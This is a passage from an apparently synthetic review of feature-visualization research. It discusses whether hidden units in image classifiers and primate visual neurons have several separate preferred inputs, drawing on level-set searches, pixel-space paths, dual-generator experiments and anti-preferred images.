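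The study also compared the distances from the peak to the furthest and nearest images that a local search found at each level. In the layer before the final classification, the ratio of these distances averaged only 1.77, so the peaks are nearly round. Near a smooth peak, the activation falls by δ at a distance of √(2δ/μ), where μ is the curvature in that direction. A ratio of 1.77 therefore means the curvature differs by a factor of about 3 between the flattest and steepest directions.

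That roundness depends on measuring distance by how different the images look. Wang found that in the generator's own coordinates, the curvatures at the peaks of AlexNet units ranged over four to nine orders of magnitude, mainly because some directions in the code space hardly change the image.

### Does a trapped search mean a separate peak?

The ratio can exceed 1 even when a level set is connected. Suppose a path of constant activation leads from near I* to a distance of 0.30, turns back to 0.20 and then continues to 0.48. A local search that maximizes distance will probably stop at 0.30, because continuing along the path would first bring it closer to I*. A global search may land on the far part and reach 0.48. The ratio would then be 1.6, about the same as in the middle layers.

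The starting points may add a bias. A random image already looks very different from I*, so a global search can end far from I* after barely moving, whereas a local search has to cover the whole distance. The level c = 0 can be used to check for this bias, because many images give a rectified unit an activation of exactly zero, and these images probably form one huge connected region. If the ratio is well above 1 at c = 0 too, part of it comes from the search method.

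Narrow peaks also raise the ratio. If the most distant images are 0.45 from I*, a local search that reaches 0.30 gives a ratio of 1.5, and one that reaches 0.15 gives a ratio of 3. The increase in higher layers could therefore be partly due to narrower peaks rather than weaker connections.

There is also a mathematical problem, because a level set can be in several pieces even if the region above it is connected. In the ring-shaped landscape, f = 1 − (r − 1)², the activation is 0.75 on two separate circles, with radii 0.5 and 1.5. The activation is higher everywhere between them, including on the ridge at radius 1. From the peak at (1, 0), a search confined to the inner circle can get at most 1.5 away, while the outer circle extends to a distance of 2.5. The ratio of these distances is 1.67, even though no barrier separates any two of the inputs with the highest activation.

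Replacing |f − c| with max(0, c − f) would avoid this by penalizing only activations below c, so the search could move freely through the region above that level. It could still get stuck, so the next step would be to use an elastic band to look for a path to I* from a distant image found by the global search. If several methods failed to find a path that stays above c, the evidence for separate peaks would be much stronger, though still not proof.

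The level-set study is still the most direct evidence so far on whether hidden units have several separate preferred inputs. It covers hundreds of units and searches the whole code space. The large ratios in the higher layers make separate peaks plausible, but the study does not measure the height of the barriers between them.

### Why pixel-space paths may not contradict separate peaks

Experiments in pixel space gave nearly the opposite impression, but they differed from the level-set study in almost every respect.

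| | Wang and Ponce | Vrabel and colleagues | Balasubramanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images allowed | those from a texture generator | any pixels | any pixels |
| Function | activation of a hidden unit | class loss | class probability |
| Threshold | 11 levels, up to the peak's activation | loss of 0.001 | small drop from the starting probability |
| Main network | adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ordinary GoogLeNet | ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
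| Evidence | searches that did not get as far | paths | paths |

The image space alone could explain the difference, as it may have for the spots and stripes of Hill and colleagues. A hidden unit's peaks could be separate among generated images but connected through images that the generator can't make.

**The function and the threshold** could also explain it, even within one space. A path can meet Vrabel and colleagues' threshold even though the score falls a long way. If the difference between two classes' scores is 30 at two peaks and 12 at the pass between them, the peaks are connected by that test but separate if the threshold is 50% of their height. The two studies could therefore disagree about the same landscape. Such a fall also barely changes the class probability, which is still above 99.999% at a difference of 12.

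**The network** is a less likely explanation. Adversarial training did not remove the connections that Balasubramanian and colleagues found, although it might be expected to close off paths that rely on faint, meaningless patterns. They tried every pair among images from five classes, and the main difference in the adversarially trained network was that faint traces of the original image sometimes remained. The high-confidence region also covered a large part of the triangle between an image and two of its altered versions, so the connections were not just thin paths. These results are for class probabilities, so adversarial training might still separate the peaks of hidden units.

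One experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher would take an output unit of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and two distant images that activate it strongly, then search for the best path between the images four times, once for each combination of space (pixels or generator codes) and function (the unit's score or the class probability). If the score stays high in pixels but not in codes, the choice of space is responsible. If the probability stays high in pixels while the score falls, the choice of function is responsible. Repeating the test on an ordinary ResNet-50 would show the effect of the network.

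### One neuron and two generators

Neurons often respond strongly to images that have nothing obvious in common. Wang and Ponce (2026) give the example of a neuron that might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. To investigate, they ran two searches at once for each recording site, one with the texture generator and one with an object generator, and mixed the two sets of images in random order. They analysed 154 of these pairs of searches.

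In V1, all ten texture searches raised the firing rate significantly, but none of the ten object searches did. In V4, 37 of 38 texture searches and 20 of 38 object searches did, and in IT, 67 of 106 texture searches and 65 of 106 object searches did. The choice of generator can therefore determine whether a search finds a strong response.

Many IT sites responded about equally to the final images from both generators, even though the images looked very different overall. The site may be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, or both images may contain the same small detail. Wang and Ponce favour the second explanation. They estimated which parts of each image best predicted the response and compared these areas between the two generators. The median correlation was 0.13 for images from the same site and 0.004 for images from different sites.

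Wang and Ponce also compared the final images using their activations in a deep layer of a network. The average similarity was 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites, a difference of only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Shared details are probably part of the explanation, but the measured overlap is small enough that some sites may still have several unrelated preferences. Wang and Ponce accept that this may happen at certain moments in the response.

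Measuring a barrier would help to distinguish the two explanations. If a site responds to a curved edge shared by a bird's neck and a plain brown surface, its firing rate should change little as everything except the edge gradually changes. If the site has two unrelated preferences, the rate should fall somewhere along every path between the two images. The path tested would have to include images that neither generator can produce, and a poorly chosen path could still make one preference look like two.

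A neuron's response to a single image also changes over time. IT neurons responded more strongly to texture images from 50 to 90 milliseconds after the image appeared, and more strongly to object images from 110 milliseconds onwards. Averaged over the whole period, the two responses were about equal. A neuron therefore has a different landscape for each time window, and a peak in one may not be a peak in another. A unit in an ordinary image classifier gives a single activation per image, so it has only one landscape.

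The study also shows that the endpoint of an unfinished search can easily be mistaken for a peak. In 55 further experiments, Wang and Ponce varied the final image from an object search along 10 to 20 directions in the code space and examined those in which the firing rate changed significantly. After searches that had reached high firing rates, 52% of these response curves were bell-shaped and 12% rose or fell steadily. After weaker searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% rose or fell steadily, as one would expect if the search had stopped partway up a hill.

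### Single images and suppressing images

Despite such results, many researchers still summarize each neuron with one image. Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, trained a network to predict the responses of more than 1,200 V4 neurons and used activation maximization to make one image for each. They then showed a monkey the images for 55 of these neurons. On average, each neuron responded more strongly to its own image than to the seven best matches from 5,000 photographs. This result is good evidence that the images lie high on the neurons' landscapes, but the experiment did not test whether there are other peaks.

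Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) studied the low end of the response landscape in *A Tale of Two Tails* and found that many V4 neurons have "anti-preferred" images, which reduce their firing below the rate for a blank grey screen. They trained models of the neurons and used them to choose the images predicted to produce the strongest and weakest responses from 500,000 photographs. When they showed these images to a monkey, the typical preferred image produced a stronger response than 98.5% of randomly chosen photographs, and the typical anti-preferred image produced a stronger response than only 5.5%. The anti-preferred images contained details as distinctive as those in the preferred ones.

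A neuron with one peak and one valley has only one preference, so this does not show that V4 neurons have several peaks. But a map of peaks alone would leave out half of what these neurons respond to. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses two simulated V1 cells to show when a valley has recognizable content. One cell compares the image with a single striped pattern, and the images that activate it least contain the same stripes in a shifted position. The other cell squares the responses to several positions of the stripes and adds them together, and the images that activate it least have nothing in common.

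Applying the same methods to −f maps the valleys. For a network unit, this works only on values from before the rectified linear unit. Gondur and colleagues found that, after that step, the responses of most units in the deeper layers of a ResNet-50 had a long tail only at the high end. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a simpler method for neurons. It passes 1.2 million photographs through a model of each neuron and keeps those with the highest and lowest predicted responses. It first gives every photograph the same overall strength within the area the neuron responds to, so that none ranks low just because it is faint.
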